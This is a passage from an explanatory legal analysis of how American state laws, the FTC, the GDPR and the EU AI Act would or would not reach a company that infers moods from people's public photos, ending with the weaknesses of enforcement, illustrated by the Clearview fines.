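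Even a complete victory over Apple might not help the woman from the beach. Apple's software is meant to tell people apart, so a ruling against it would not settle whether BIPA covers software that only scores expressions. But our company would be in a weaker position than Apple in one respect, because it keeps its files on its own servers, while Apple can dispute whether it possesses data stored on its customers' phones.

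### Other American rules

Texas also regulates records of face geometry, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case about face recognition in photos. Under an amendment in force since January 2026, a picture being online doesn't by itself show that the person in it consented, unless that person made it public. Texas law may therefore protect the woman better in photos her sister posts than in photos she posts herself.

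California takes a different approach, which suits this case rather well. Its privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of someone, including their psychological trends. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask for their data are entitled to see such inferences, even those drawn from public information. If the woman knew which company to ask, and it was big enough for the law to apply, she could demand to see her mood score and anything else it had inferred about her.

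Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, and it allows private lawsuits. The Act seems intended to cover labels such as "possible depression". But it also excludes some information that people have made public themselves, so a company that uses only public posts could argue that it is exempt.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices nationwide. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo-storage app that misled users about face recognition, and made it delete the models it developed using their photos. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years, after the chain's system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

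Unlike Everalbum, which had made promises to its users, our company has promised the woman nothing, so the FTC would probably have to show that its conduct was unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that she couldn't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to others. She couldn't avoid scoring she didn't know about, but a substantial injury would be hard to show until somebody used the score against her, as Rite Aid's staff did when they followed or searched people.

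### Where the rules run out

A man who privately asks a chatbot what his former girlfriend was feeling in her photos is largely beyond the reach of European law. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* makes clear that he isn't a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system, because he isn't acting professionally. He would lose the GDPR exemption if he published a timeline of her moods on an open web page, since the Court of Justice decided in *Lindqvist* (2003) that putting people's details online for anyone to read isn't a household activity. He would come under the AI Act if he regularly made money from such analysis.

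The chatbot's provider can't use the household exemption, but its duties under the AI Act depend partly on the product's stated purpose. Paul, Weiss interprets the Commission's draft guidance to mean that providers of general-purpose systems should consistently exclude high-risk uses in their documentation and contracts if they want to avoid the high-risk rules. This gives providers a legal reason to forbid emotion recognition in their terms.

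Consumer products are another, narrower gap. The AI Act doesn't ban an advertiser, insurer or dating app from inferring customers' emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) would class many such products as high-risk, including games that measure players' frustration and smart watches that track moods, even if only the wearer sees the results. A photo app that gave its users a mood diary would presumably be high-risk too. Until December 2027, such products must comply with the GDPR and the duty to inform, but not with the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and oversight.

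Germany's regulator notes in *Prohibited practices* that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding, so a court could draw a different line between detecting a smile and inferring an emotion.

Enforcement is probably the biggest weakness. National authorities will do most of it under the AI Act, and the European Commission's AI Office can step in only in certain cases, such as when a very large platform builds the system into its service. A company that fails to inform people can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, according to the Commission, but the fine can be hard to collect if the company has no office in Europe. French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 for its face database. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024, complaining that the earlier fines hadn't changed its behaviour, and said it would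 look into holding the directors personally liable.

In 2023, a British tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine against Clearview because its customers were foreign law enforcement agencies. A higher tribunal sided with the ICO on the main question of jurisdiction in October 2025, more than three years after the fine. Clearview was easy to find, since newspapers had written about it and it advertised what it did. Regulators might never learn about a company that quietly sells mood scores to a few insurers unless an employee or a customer reported it.
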